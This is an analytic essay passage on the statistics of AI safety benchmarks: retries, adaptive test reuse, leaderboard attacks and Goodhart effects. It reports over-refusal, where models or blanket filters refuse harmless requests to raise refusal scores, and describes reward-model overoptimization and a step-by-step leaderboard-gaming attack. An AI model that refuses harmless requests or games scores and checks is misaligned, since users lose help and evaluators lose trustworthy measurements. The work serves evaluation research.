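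Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, measured how much improvement is lost when the rule for accepting changes is strict, using a task unrelated to safety. A language model proposed up to eight changes to a classification program in each of 200 rounds, and the rule decided which to keep. When the rule took the change that looked best, about 19% of the accepted changes brought no real improvement. A stricter rule, which divided a 5% error allowance equally among all 1,600 possible comparisons, accepted no such changes. However, with 2,000 test examples it also rejected many real improvements, and the final gain was 2.35 percentage points, compared with 7.04 under the first rule. With 10,000 examples, the gains were much closer, at 6.90 points under the stricter rule and 7.19 under the first.

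Sun and colleagues' own rule also accepted no false improvements, and it reached 7.02 points with only 2,000 examples. It uses a quarter of its error allowance on the first round, when large improvements are easiest to find. It reveals only whether it accepted a change, not the score.

Counting and disclosing attempts does not by itself hold back any safe models, and it can be very informative. Suppose the five good developers have 98% models, everyone who fails may try once more, and nobody repairs anything. About 6% of the models that pass on the first try are substandard, compared with 57% of those that pass on the second. Without the record of attempts, a buyer can't tell these groups apart.

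Developers currently disclose much less than this. In nine public documents about models released from 2023 to 2025, Kaur found only one result that gave exact counts of both harmful replies and trials. Kaur's proposed reporting template includes both counts but has no field for earlier checkpoints that failed. Developers would also have a reason to undercount their attempts, so a regulator would need to run the test itself or log every attempt.

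A regulator can also let evidence accumulate, so that bad results count against the applicant. *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas, 2026) analyzes rules based on a running measure of evidence. For an ineffective product, the expected value of this measure is at most 1, no matter when the applicant stops testing. The chance that it ever reaches 100 is therefore at most 1%. If approval is worth 100 times the entry fee and requires a value of 100, the maker of an ineffective product can't expect a profit, however long it keeps testing. But the theory assumes the product stays the same throughout, whereas AI developers usually change their models between attempts.

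The second test offers the best tradeoff in the table. When developers get five tries at the first test, adding the second cuts the share of passing models that are substandard from 22% to about 0.6%, while holding back only 9% of 98% models. It requires writing 500 more prompts and keeping them secret. If developers may retake the second test, false passes accumulate again.

### Luck or repair?

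All these calculations assume that each retry is a new draw from models of the same quality. Developers can reasonably object that they fix faults between attempts. A failed test shows them what to repair, and the model that passes later may really be safer. In that case, penalizing retries would discourage improvements that the test should encourage.

If even half of the developers who fail with a 95% model raise it to 98% before their second try, the share of substandard models among those that pass on that try falls from 57% to about 2%.

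A case from China could fit either explanation. Euronews (2024) relays a Financial Times report that an AI company failed the government's first round of testing for reasons unclear to it, and later passed. According to NBC Chicago's account of the same report, the company spent months "guessing and adjusting" before its second attempt. A company that doesn't know why it failed will struggle to fix the specific fault, but months of changes may still have improved the model.

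*Verification-Gated Redraw and Repair for Local Small Language Models* (2026) directly compares answers that passed on the first try with answers that passed later, though not on safety tasks. Two models could retry tasks until an answer passed a set of public checks, and the experimenters later ran separate final tests. For one model, 17 of the 54 answers accepted on the first try failed the final tests, as did 8 of the 15 accepted later. For the other, 9 of 49 and 2 of 13 failed. Later passes were therefore less reliable for one model and about as reliable for the other, but the numbers are too small to show whether later passes are generally less reliable.

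The most useful evidence would come from testing the failed and passing versions on the same new prompts. If the pass was luck, the two should do about equally well. If the developer raised the share of safe replies from 95% to 98%, the expected number of unsafe replies on 500 new prompts would fall from 25 to 10, a drop that is usually easy to detect. Smaller improvements take many more prompts to detect. By Kaur's calculation, detecting a drop in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5% with 80% power takes about 3,700 prompts for each version.

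Results on the original prompts can also help show whether a model really improved. Suppose its unsafe replies fall from 25 to 15. Sun and colleagues' method counts how many replies changed in each direction. If ten became safe and none became unsafe, the chance of such a lopsided result without real improvement is about 0.1%. If 20 became safe and ten became unsafe, it is about 5%. But even a lopsided result can mislead if the developer trained on the prompts the model had failed.

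Regulators could also compare pass rates across developers if they see every attempt. In the example without repair, about 15 developers take the test a second time, and on average 0.5 of them pass. If seven passed, luck would be an unlikely explanation. A log of what each developer changed between attempts would also help, because rerunning an unchanged model doesn't repair it.

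## Does a whole field's reuse of one test set make its scores unreliable?

In the calculations so far, each attempt was independent of earlier scores. In practice, developers look at earlier scores, keep what seemed to work and build the next model on it. This adaptive reuse of the test set can inflate scores even if no developer ever sees a test item, because each score reveals a little about the items.

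Suppose a developer compares two sets of instructions for its model, which score 95.8% and 96.2%. The gap may come only from the particular prompts in the test, but the developer keeps the second set and refines it. If it publishes the result, competitors may copy the instructions, and their models gain any advantage that was due to chance. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021), a paper on measuring this effect, notes that each published model carries some information about the test set, which newer models inherit. The models are then no longer independent of the test set, so the usual margins of error don't apply.

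Small gains from chance can also accumulate. Suppose a developer separately tests 100 minor changes to a model, none of which affects its true safety. On a given test, each change moves the score up or down by chance, with a standard deviation of 0.05 points. Adopting only the best-scoring change raises the score by about 0.13 points. Adopting every change that raised the score gains about 2 points, if the effects add up.

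### Two scales of error

Adaptive data analysis, the branch of statistics that studies this problem, distinguishes two cases. If developers fix all *k* models before seeing any score on a test of *n* items, the largest error among the *k* scores is on the order of

√(log *k* / *n*)

If they choose models in the light of earlier scores, a simple strategy can push the error to the order of

√(*k* / *n*)

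as Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, explain. With 100 models and 5,000 items, the first formula gives about 3 percentage points and the second about 14. Both leave out constant factors, so they show how fast the error can grow better than they show its size. With 10,000 models, the first rises only to 4.3 points, while the second exceeds 100 points, which means that it no longer guarantees anything. Holding the second at 3 points for 100 models would take about 111,000 items.

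Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe a strategy that produces this faster growth. They had in mind Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions, where contestants submit answers to a test and see only their score. If each item has two possible answers, a contestant who knows nothing about the subject can proceed as follows:

1. Submit *k* lists of random answers.
2. Note the score of each list.
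3. Throw away the lists that scored below 50%.
4. For each item, take the answer that most of the remaining lists give, and submit the result.

On a test of 5,000 items, the lists that survive the third step are right 50.56% of the time on average. That is a tiny advantage, but it applies to every item, and a vote amplifies it. If 500 lists each have a 50.56% chance of being right about an item, their majority is right about 60% of the time. The same calculation gives these expected scores:

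| Random lists submitted | Best single list | Majority vote | Majority vote on new items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 51.8% | 53.2% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 52.3% | 60.0% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 52.7% | 79% | 50% |

Picking the luckiest of many attempts inflates the best single list's score, but this inflation barely grows as lists are added. The majority vote's score keeps rising, although its maker has learned only which way the hidden answers lean. With 100 lists it gains 3.2 points instead of 14, because the constant factor for this attack is only about 0.23. Only the final submission depends on earlier scores, so one adaptive step is enough to produce this gain.

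Blum and Hardt simulated the attack with 12,000 random labels, of which a leaderboard used 4,000. The attack strongly inflated the attacker's leaderboard score, but the same submission stayed at chance level on the other 8,000 labels.

### What happened on real benchmarks

If ordinary researchers behaved like this attacker, popular benchmarks would soon have become useless. Studies published in 2019 found little sign of that.

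In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two collections of labelled photographs that researchers had used for almost ten years to compare image-recognition programs. They took 10,000 new images for ImageNet and 2,000 for CIFAR-10 from the original sources, and followed the original labelling instructions as closely as they could. Every model they tested was less accurate on the new sets than on the originals, by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10.

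A drop like this could mean that researchers had fitted their models to the old images, or that the new images were harder. To find out which, Recht and colleagues compared models from different years. Later models had more opportunity to adapt to the old test, so if adaptation were the main cause, their lead over earlier models should have shrunk on the new one. Instead, it grew. Each extra point on the old CIFAR-10 test corresponded to about 1.7 extra points on the new one, and each extra point on the old ImageNet test to about 1.1. The best CIFAR-10 model's accuracy fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, while that of a widely used older design fell from 93.0% to 84.9%. The ranking of the models hardly changed.

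This comparison could miss some overfitting, meaning adjustment to the quirks of the old items. Models near 100% naturally lose fewer points on a harder test than weaker models do, which could hide some of the effect. Recht and colleagues also acknowledge that reuse might have inflated all the models' scores by about the same amount, which would not show up in the comparison.

However, there is good evidence that harder images caused most of the drop. Recht and colleagues drew three new ImageNet tests from the same pool of candidates, using different rules about how often crowd workers had to agree that an image matched its label. Compared with the original test, average accuracy changed by −11.8, −3.2 and +2.1 points. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) later found that this way of selecting images had introduced a bias. Correcting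 for it left about 3.6 (±1.5) of the 11.7 points unexplained. Reuse may explain some of that remainder, but so may other differences between the two sets.

Kaggle allows a cleaner comparison because its organizers split the test data in advance. Contestants see their scores on the public part throughout the competition, and the private part decides the final ranking. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Shankar et al., 2019) compared the two rankings in over 100 competitions and found "little evidence of substantial overfitting". Both parts come from the same source, so this result doesn't depend on rebuilding a dataset. But a competition is much shorter than the time a major benchmark stays in use, and Kaggle limits how often contestants can submit.

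*On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) directly measured the effect of using test scores to choose a model's training settings, such as how fast it learns. Textbooks forbid this and tell researchers to use separate validation data. In each run, the experimenters trained a model once with each of 30 random combinations of settings. They picked one winner by validation score and another by test score, then compared the two winners' test scores. They did 30 runs for each of eight models on each of five image and language benchmarks, training 36,000 models in total.

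Choosing settings on the test set raised the average score by 0.1 to 0.2 points on CIFAR-10 and by 1.0 to 1.6 points on a test of whether two sentences have the same meaning. In nearly half of the CIFAR-10 runs, choosing without the test set led to the same settings. When all eight models had their settings chosen on the test set, their ranking stayed the same on three benchmarks, and two adjacent models swapped places on each of the other two.

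Fregonara and colleagues conclude that choosing settings on the test set is fairly harmless and that researchers should openly report it. That conclusion holds best when everyone does it. On the sentence-meaning test, the two leading models scored 86.2% and 86.0% when researchers chose settings on validation data. If researchers had used the test set for only the second model, it would have scored 87.1% and taken first place. The experiment also covers a mild form of reuse, because the 30 combinations of settings did not depend on earlier scores. The advantage therefore comes from picking the best of 30, as in the calculations for fixed models. Fregonara and colleagues note that search methods that learn from earlier results could inflate scores more, and that they did not measure how inflation builds up as many groups reuse the same test.

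*Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) examines collections of tuning runs to find how often continued searching led to settings that did worse on new data than an earlier choice. This happened in almost no runs in some collections but in more than half of the runs in others, where more than 15% of runs were severe cases. These searches used validation data, not a well-known test set, but the results show that the harm from reuse depends heavily on the data and the procedure.

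### Why reuse did less damage than theory allows

Blum and Hardt suggest that researchers mostly ignore small differences in scores. Their Ladder method makes this habit an explicit rule for running a leaderboard. The leaderboard stores the best score so far. If a new submission beats it by more than a set margin, the leaderboard publishes the new score, rounded to a multiple of that margin. Otherwise, it repeats the stored score, and the contestant learns only that the submission was not a clear improvement.

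This works because clear records are rare. With a margin of one point, a score can improve at most 100 times between 0% and 100%, however many submissions there are, so the leaderboard has few opportunities to reveal anything about the hidden answers. In the random-list attack, each record makes the next one less likely, and the number of records grows only with log *k*.

Blum and Hardt prove that the error of the published record is at most on the order of (log *k* / *n*)^(1/3). For 100 submissions and 5,000 items, this is about 10 points, not much better than 14 points. The benefit is larger with more submissions, since 10,000 raise the limit only to about 12 points. The guarantee is also conservative, since the Ladder's error in the simulated attack was no larger than expected from the best of *k* random lists.

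If researchers use a test only to check whether their latest model clearly beats the previous best, they are in effect following the Ladder's rule without a computer enforcing it. This explanation fits the history of ImageNet, where most attention went to one headline number. But it depends on whose previous best counts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that a contestant can defeat the Ladder by opening a new account for each submission, because an account with no record always receives its score. Twenty developers who each publish their first result also reveal twenty scores, whether or not any of them beats the field. Anyone can learn from the published list, even though the developers aren't coordinating an attack. A leaderboard can avoid this by comparing each newcomer with the record for the whole field.

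*Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) describes how a determined attacker can overfit even a leaderboard that uses the Ladder. The attacker watches for each new record, keeps the feature that produced it and adds the next feature on top.

Mania and colleagues offer a different explanation, based on how much models resemble each other. They compared 66 ImageNet models in pairs and counted the images on which both were right or both were wrong. Two models that are each right 75% of the time and make mistakes independently should agree on 62.5% of the images (0.75² + 0.25²). Across all the pairs, the expected agreement if mistakes were independent was 62%, but the actual agreement was 85%.

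As in the earlier calculations with correlated errors, a test set tends to overrate or underrate similar models together, so a hundred of them are far less likely to include an extreme error than a hundred unrelated ones. For the 50,000 images used to test ImageNet models, a standard calculation guarantees with 95% confidence that about 257,000 models fixed in advance would all score within one point of their true accuracy. Accounting for similarity raises that number about fourfold. For models chosen using earlier test results, the improvement depends on conditions that Mania and colleagues did not verify in practice. Similarity also creates a safety risk, because similar models can all have the same weakness.

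Mania and colleagues expect that several of these explanations apply at once. They also mention other researchers' finding that overfitting is harder when there are more possible answers. ImageNet has 1,000 categories, but many safety tests score each reply only as safe or unsafe, so they may lack this protection.

### More scores give developers more to react to

The Ladder argument assumes one score and therefore one record. A benchmark that reports separate results for several tasks can have many records, because a model that is mediocre overall may be best for a user who cares mainly about one task. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, work out how much this weakens the Ladder's protection.

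In an example adapted from theirs, three models are tested one after another on a benchmark with two categories. The first fails 10% of items in category A and 90% in category B. The second fails 40% in both, and the third fails 90% in A and 10% in B. With equal weights, their overall failure rates are 50%, 40% and 50%. A Ladder leaderboard would publish the second model's score as a new record and publish nothing about the third. But a user who cares only about category B would want the third. To serve that user, the benchmark has to publish another result, which future developers can also exploit.

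Allouah and Duchi measure this by counting how many successive models can each become the best by a clear margin under some weighting of the categories. The count is small when there is only one score, but it can grow exponentially with the number of categories. They then ask how large a test must be to keep the best score accurate for every possible weighting, assuming that developers adapt in the most damaging way and organizers use the best possible rule for releasing results.

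For a fixed number of categories, the required number of test items, *n*, grows with the log of the number of submissions, *k*, as it would without adaptation. Once the number of categories reaches some constant multiple of log *k*, *n* grows with √*k*. A leaderboard that publishes exact scores needs even more items, because keeping √(*k*/*n*) constant requires *n* to grow in proportion to *k*. Adding well-chosen noise to the results reduces this growth to √*k*. Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 doubles log *k* but multiplies √*k* by ten.

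A benchmark doesn't need many categories to lose the Ladder's protection, because log *k* grows slowly and is only about 9 for 10,000 submissions. But the theorem doesn't give a usable value for the constant, so we can't use it to determine whether 10 categories are too many or 100 are safe. The result also assumes that users may combine the categories with any weights. If they compare models on only one category at a time, the number of categories has to be of the order of *k* before the required test size grows with √*k*.

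To see whether the problem could arise on real data, Allouah and Duchi attacked saved results from four language-model benchmarks. They chose two existing models with complementary strengths and created thousands of routers (programs that send each prompt to one model or the other), each following a random rule. They could calculate each router's score from the saved results without running the models again. They then built a final router by majority vote among the rules that had scored well, much as in Blum and Hardt's attack.

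The researchers split each benchmark's items into a reused part, which supplied the scores, and a held-out part, which they used only at the end. They compared two kinds of feedback. In one, the attacker saw an overall score only when a router set a new record. In the other, the attacker saw a router's score on every task, unless an earlier submission was at least as good on all tasks and better on at least one. They repeated each attack 250 times with different splits and counted false winners, which were final routers that beat or tied every real model on the reused part but not on the held-out part.

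| Benchmark | Tasks or categories | Reused items | Submissions | False winners, per-task scores | False winners, one overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 5 | 1,064 | 32,768 | 93.2% | 56.0% |
| LiveBench | 6 | 204 | 2,048 | 88.4% | 76.0% |
| HELM Lite | 10 | 2,721 | 32,768 | 99.2% | 0.8% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 6 | 1,278 | 32,768 | 100% | 61.2% |
| Average | | | | 95.2% | 48.5% |

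No final router came first on the held-out items, so every apparent win was false. On HELM Lite, the attacker with per-task feedback saw results for almost 13,000 random routers on average, while the attacker with only overall scores saw almost none. That explains most of the difference between 99.2% and 0.8%. On the other three benchmarks, giving a single overall score was still far from safe, even though it revealed only about two records among the random routers.

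Requiring a clear margin of improvement reduces false winners. On HELM Capabilities, when a router had to beat every earlier submission by more than half a point under some weighting before its results appeared, the rate of false winners fell to 66.8% with per-task feedback and to 8.4% with one overall score. Larger margins reduced both rates further, but they can also hide real improvements.

These percentages don't estimate how often published leaderboards have false leaders. No ordinary developer submits 32,768 random routers, and the attacker picked two models that left plenty of room for apparent gains. Allouah and Duchi explicitly leave open how often normal development runs into this weakness. Answering that would require tracing which comparisons developers responded to and checking the resulting gains on new items. Their work does show that the good record of single-score benchmarks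 may not extend to benchmarks with many scores.

### What this means for safety suites

All of this evidence comes from capability tests or from theory, so applying it to safety is an inference. A safety benchmark with a secret test set, one headline score and few submissions resembles the cases in which reuse did little harm to rankings. But if reuse raises every model's score equally, it can still push unsafe models over a pass mark without changing the rankings. In the earlier 500-prompt example, one extra point from reuse would raise the 95% model's chance of passing from 2% to about 15%.

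Suites that publish many category scores probably face a larger risk. Buyers could reasonably weight AILuminate's 12 hazard categories differently. A school might care most about self-harm, and a bank about financial advice. If developers respond to all these comparisons, more lucky results will look like progress worth copying. Chance also moves category scores more than the overall score. But a developer who works on its worst category each time is comparing scores in one category at a time, and the theory predicts a much smaller risk for such comparisons.

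The number of evaluations also matters. An organizer that runs a secret test can limit each developer to a few runs, which prevents attacks that need thousands of submissions. It can't limit runs of a public test, because developers run it on their own computers, where they can also see which prompts a model failed.

Hiding the category scores would reduce the risk of overfitting, but a single average could look excellent even if a model handled suicidal users badly. A reasonable compromise would be to publish category scores for finished models but give developers detailed feedback only on practice prompts. Developers could still learn from one another's published results, though much more slowly.

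The best way to measure how much reuse has distorted a safety benchmark would be to repeat the ImageNet experiment with new prompts from the same source and models from several years. Recht, Roelofs, Fregonara and their colleagues all studied capability tests, so their results can't replace this experiment. AILuminate's design would make it fairly easy, because another 12,000 prompts from the pool behind its practice and official sets would serve as a matched new test. If a model violates the rules in 2% of its replies, the difference between its two scores would have a standard error of about 0.18 percentage points, so inflation of half a point would usually be detectable. If the gap were larger for models whose developers had run the official test many times, reuse would be a likely cause.

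## What happens when scores move beyond the range where the benchmark was checked?

Extremal Goodhart becomes a risk when developers push scores above the range where anyone has checked them against real behaviour. That check covered only the models available at the time. *Embedded Agency* compares regressional Goodhart to interpolation, which estimates between known points, and extremal Goodhart to extrapolation, which estimates beyond them. Extremal Goodhart is harder to anticipate because behaviour can change sharply outside the known range.

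### A refusal score that turns around

In *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, Manheim (2018) lists two forms of extremal failure. In one, the measure is too simple and leaves out a factor that later dominates. In the other, which Manheim calls a regime change, the system starts to follow a different rule.

Suppose a benchmark measures the share of harmful requests a model refuses. In real use, 20% of requests on dangerous topics are harmful and 80% are harmless, such as a parent asking what to do after a child has swallowed pills. Refusing a harmless request also counts as a failure, so true safety is 0.2 times the share of harmful requests refused plus 0.8 times the share of harmless requests answered.

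| Harmful requests refused (the score) | Harmless requests refused | True safety |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 2% | 92.4% |
| 80% | 2% | 94.4% |
| 90% | 2% | 96.4% |
| 95% | 4% | 95.8% |
| 99% | 15% | 87.8% |

Researchers who checked this benchmark on models scoring 70% to 90% would find that true safety rises two points for every ten-point rise in score. Extending that rule to a model scoring 99% gives an estimate of 98.2% true safety, which is more than ten points too high. The estimate is wrong because the measure ignored refusals of harmless requests, which stayed at 2% throughout the range the researchers checked.

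As an example of a regime change, suppose a developer whose model scores 95% adds a filter that blocks every message mentioning drugs, weapons or self-harm. The score rises to 99.5%, but the model now refuses 60% of harmless requests and its true safety falls to 52%. Data from earlier models could not have predicted this drop, because those models responded to the user's intent and the filter responds only to the topic. Adding harmless requests to the test would reveal the damage in both cases.

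Real models show a similar pattern. *SSP-Bench* (Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil, 2026) tested models on newly generated harmful requests and on harmless requests that sound risky. The table groups the 14 models in the paper's main results by how many of the harmful requests each model handled safely.

| Harmful requests handled safely | Models | Harmless requests answered, average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
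| Below 90% | 8 | 97.4% | 89.2% |
| 93% to 97% | 3 | 95.3% | 92.8% |
| Above 99% | 3 | 79.7% | 67.8% |

The three models that scored above 99% were also the three least willing to answer harmless requests. Below that level, models that handled harmful requests better were only slightly less willing to answer harmless ones. The models are different and mostly come from different companies, so the comparison doesn't prove that raising any one model's score would have had the same effect.

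### Can several developers push a score too far together?

Manheim also describes group overoptimization, in which no single actor pushes a measure too far but the group does. The measure *M* equals the goal *G* up to a point *a*. Beyond that point, *G* becomes *a* − *M*, so further increases in *M* lower *G*. Each actor can raise *M* by less than *a*, but their contributions add up to more than *a*.

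Let *a* be 10, and let three actors each contribute 4.

| Actors who contribute | Measure | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| One | 4 | 4 |
| Two | 8 | 8 |
| Three | 12 | −2 |

Any two of the three actors could contribute without harm, but the third contribution leaves the goal lower than if nobody had contributed. This can happen even if no actor is careless or hostile. If they agreed to contribute only 3 each, both the measure and the goal would stop at 9. In a related model, each actor sees only its own variable, so nobody notices the total approaching the threshold. Manheim's example is overfishing, where each group watches its local fish while the whole population nears collapse.

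This model doesn't transfer directly to safety benchmarks. Fishing fleets draw on one stock of fish, but AI developers train separate models, so one company's blanket refusals don't make a competitor's model refuse more. If three developers each add 4 points to their own model's score, all three models are still below the turning point.

However, developers publish methods and training data, and a later developer can combine them. Suppose three companies each publish a set of refusal examples that adds 4 points to a model scoring 87%. Each company checks its own set and finds that a model at 91% still answers harmless requests normally. A fourth company that trains on all three sets might reach 99%, a level nobody has checked. That would be group overoptimization inside a single model. But the fourth company is better placed than the fishers because it can test the combined model on harmless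 requests before release, so it risks releasing a model that refuses them only if it relies on the benchmark score instead.

Developers also share the benchmark's credibility as a predictor of safety. A regulator interprets a score of 97% by what such scores have meant in the past. With the weights used above, a model that scores 97% has a true safety of 97.8% if it refuses 2% of harmless requests, but only 87.4% if it refuses 15%. If one in ten models at this score refuses 15%, and the rest refuse 2%, their average true safety is 96.8%. If eight in ten do, it is 89.5%. Each developer that switches to blanket refusals lowers the average by only about one point, so no single company does much to discredit the benchmark. This shared loss of credibility is the closest match to Manheim's idea, but it has no turning point because each additional developer does about the same damage.

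### How the size of the largest errors matters

To show how the tail of the error distribution matters, El-Mhamdi and Hoang write the measure as *M* = *G* + *ξ*, where *G* is the goal and *ξ* is the error. They keep only the options with the highest values of *M* and examine how well *M* still tracks *G* among those options. More selection is useless for the goal in a weak Goodhart effect and harmful to it in a strong one.

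| Distribution of the goal | Distribution of the error | What happens as selection gets stricter |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | The goal keeps rising, and the correlation fades very slowly |
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | Exponential | The goal levels off |
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | Power law | The goal rises, then falls back to its average without selection |
| Power law | Power law with a thinner tail | The measure becomes an excellent guide |
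| Power law | Power law with a much thicker tail | The measure and the goal become negatively correlated |

In a power law, huge values are rare but much more common than under a bell curve. When a goal of at most 1 has errors of this kind, an option with goal *g* that clears a high threshold *m* has an average measure of

*m* + (*m* − *g*) / (*β* − 2)

where a larger *β* means a thinner tail. With *β* = 3.5 and a threshold of 2, an option with a goal of 0.9 averages 2.7, and one with a goal of 0.2 averages 3.2. Poor options need a larger error to clear the threshold, and with power-law errors those that manage it tend to clear it by more. The highest scores therefore go disproportionately to poor options.

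How strictly developers can safely select on a measure depends heavily on the tail of its error distribution. Suppose the measure and the goal have an overall correlation of 0.99. If the errors follow a power law, El-Mhamdi and Hoang's rough rule is to keep at least the top 14%, and safely keeping only the top 1% would take a correlation of 0.99995. If the errors are normal, their corresponding rule allows keeping as few as the top one in 50 billion.

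A benchmark score can't exceed 100%, so its errors can't have the unbounded tails in these theorems. But a few large errors are enough to produce the same rise and fall. Suppose 98 models have accurate scores, with true safety spread evenly from 90% to 97%. Two more have a true safety of 85% but score 98%, because the evaluator misses the kind of harmful reply they give.

| Top scorers kept, out of 100 | Average true safety |
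|---|---|
| 100 | 93.3% |
| 50 | 94.9% |
| 25 | 95.3% |
| 10 | 94.4% |
| 2 | 85.0% |

Being more selective helps until about a quarter of the models remain, and then it hurts. A larger field is also more likely to contain a model that scores beyond the range where the benchmark was checked.

Most of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's theorems assume that the error is independent of the goal. The refusal example violates this assumption because blanket refusals raise the score while lowering true safety. Their one theorem without this assumption covers a worst case, in which the errors have the thickest tails for the worst options. The goal can then fall without limit, even though the errors average zero at every level of the goal.

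Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, study two kinds of dependence in more detail. For normal distributions centred on zero, the average goal of options that score above a high threshold *m* is roughly

*m* × (τ² + *c*) / (τ² + σ² + 2*c*)

where τ² is the variance of the goal, σ² the variance of the error and *c* their covariance. With *c* = 0, the fraction is the share of a score's lead that is real under ordinary shrinkage. If τ² is 4 and σ² is 1, the fraction is 0.8 without dependence, 0.71 with a covariance of 1 and exactly 1 with a covariance of −1. As long as the goal varies more than the error, stricter selection keeps improving the goal even as the correlation fades to zero. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this a benign Goodhart effect.

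The fraction holds for normal distributions in general, so it also applies when the error varies more than the goal. If τ² is 1, σ² is 4 and *c* is −1.5, the fraction is −0.25, and higher scores go with lower values of the goal even though every tail is thin. That could happen at the top of a crowded safety leaderboard if the models hardly differ in true safety and some gain points by refusing indiscriminately.

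In Majka and El-Mhamdi's second case, the errors follow a power law, and large errors occur where the goal's value is low. Optimizing the measure then drives the goal to its minimum, and does so faster when the tail is thinner. This is only one constructed example, but it undermines the rule that thicker tails are always worse. To predict the harm, we would need to know which models have the large errors as well as how thick the tail is.

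The evidence for this is mathematical, apart from El-Mhamdi and Hoang's small simulation of a content recommender. Their measure underestimated how addicted users would become to what they had already seen. Across 100,000 candidate algorithms, the measure and the goal correlated at 0.8. The algorithm that scored highest on the measure, at 61,099, scored only 986 on the goal, while the best available algorithm scored 56,539. None of this shows how thick the tails of real safety scores are, and Majka and El-Mhamdi call for measurements in practical applications.

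### A measured rise and fall

The classic experiment on this pattern is in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Developers often train chatbots with a reward model, which predicts which of two replies a person would prefer. The experiment tested what happens when a chatbot is optimized too hard against such predictions. Because human ratings were too expensive, Gao, Schulman and Hilton used one large reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models on its ratings, optimized replies against the smaller models, and tracked how the large one rated the results.

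They used two methods. In best-of-*n* sampling, the chatbot writes *n* replies and the small reward model picks its favourite. In reinforcement learning, training changes the chatbot itself. Let *d* be the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the replies have moved from those of the original chatbot. The true reward, as the large model rates it, followed these curves:

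*R*(*d*) = *d* (α − β*d*) for best-of-*n* sampling

*R*(*d*) = *d* (α − β log *d*) for reinforcement learning

Here α describes the early gains and β describes how quickly they turn into losses. For best-of-*n*, the true reward peaks at *d* = α/(2β). With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak is 1.25, at about 1,400 candidate replies. With 60,000 candidates, the true reward falls to 1.16, even though the small reward model gives the chosen replies higher scores than ever. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula using up to 1,000 candidates and then tested it successfully on up to 60,000.

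Regressional Goodhart would make the true reward rise more slowly than the proxy, but it wouldn't make the true reward fall. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute most of the fall to extremal Goodhart, as the replies move away from those the small reward model was trained on. For example, a reward model may learn to score longer answers higher and keep doing so after extra length has stopped helping. Larger reward models and more training data reduced the problem. By their formula, retraining the reward model at intervals should also help, but only with the extremal part of the error.

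The experiment is limited as evidence about safety benchmarks because the judge was a model, the reward concerned the general quality of replies, and there was only one optimizer. A reward model also rates every candidate reply, while a benchmark gives developers far fewer scores, so the turn might come much later on a benchmark, or not at all.

Later theory has made the problem look harder to avoid. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a penalty for moving away from the original chatbot had about the same effect as stopping early. Majka and El-Mhamdi cite a 2024 proof that, with heavy-tailed rewards, such a penalty can't prevent the failure, because some version of the chatbot always has a very high proxy reward, a low penalty and a low true reward.

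Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, so developers need a firm limit on how far they optimize general-purpose AI. They seem right that the point can't be located for safety benchmarks. Gao and colleagues could predict where the true reward would peak only because they could measure it and fit curves to it, and users of a safety benchmark have no such measurement. Maier and colleagues' further claim that harm is the plausible default is weaker, since the theorems behind it show only that harm occurs under certain distributions of error.

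### Do safety scores hold up on new prompts?

Two recent studies compared scores on established safety tests with scores on new material. Both found large differences, which could be due to either overfitting or harder items, as with the new ImageNet tests.

Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten guardrail models, filters that classify a request as harmful or harmless before a chatbot answers it. The test used 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones. Qwen3Guard-8B had the best overall accuracy, but its accuracy was 57.2 points lower on the new prompts than on the public ones. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B had the smallest drop, at 6.5 points.

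Part of these drops comes from a change in the mix of prompts. About 500 of the 1,300 public prompts are harmless, compared with 10 of the 145 new ones, so a filter that lets nearly everything through does much better on the public set. Young also gives each filter's accuracy on all the harmful prompts, which makes it possible to calculate the drop on harmful prompts alone. The last column is a range because the results don't show how many of the ten harmless new prompts each filter classified correctly.

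| Filter | Public prompts | New prompts | Drop, in points | Drop on harmful prompts alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 57.2 | 53 to 62 |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 45.6 | 39 to 48 |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 37.9 | 31 to 40 |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 66.2% | 27.6% | 38.6 | 18 to 27 |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 26.2 | −6 to 3 |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 6.5 | −4 to 5 |

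The change in mix explains essentially all of LlamaGuard-3-8B's drop and much of ShieldGemma-2B's, but little or none of the drop for the three filters that did best on the public prompts. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B's steady performance is little reason to recommend it, since it caught only about half of the harmful prompts in each set.

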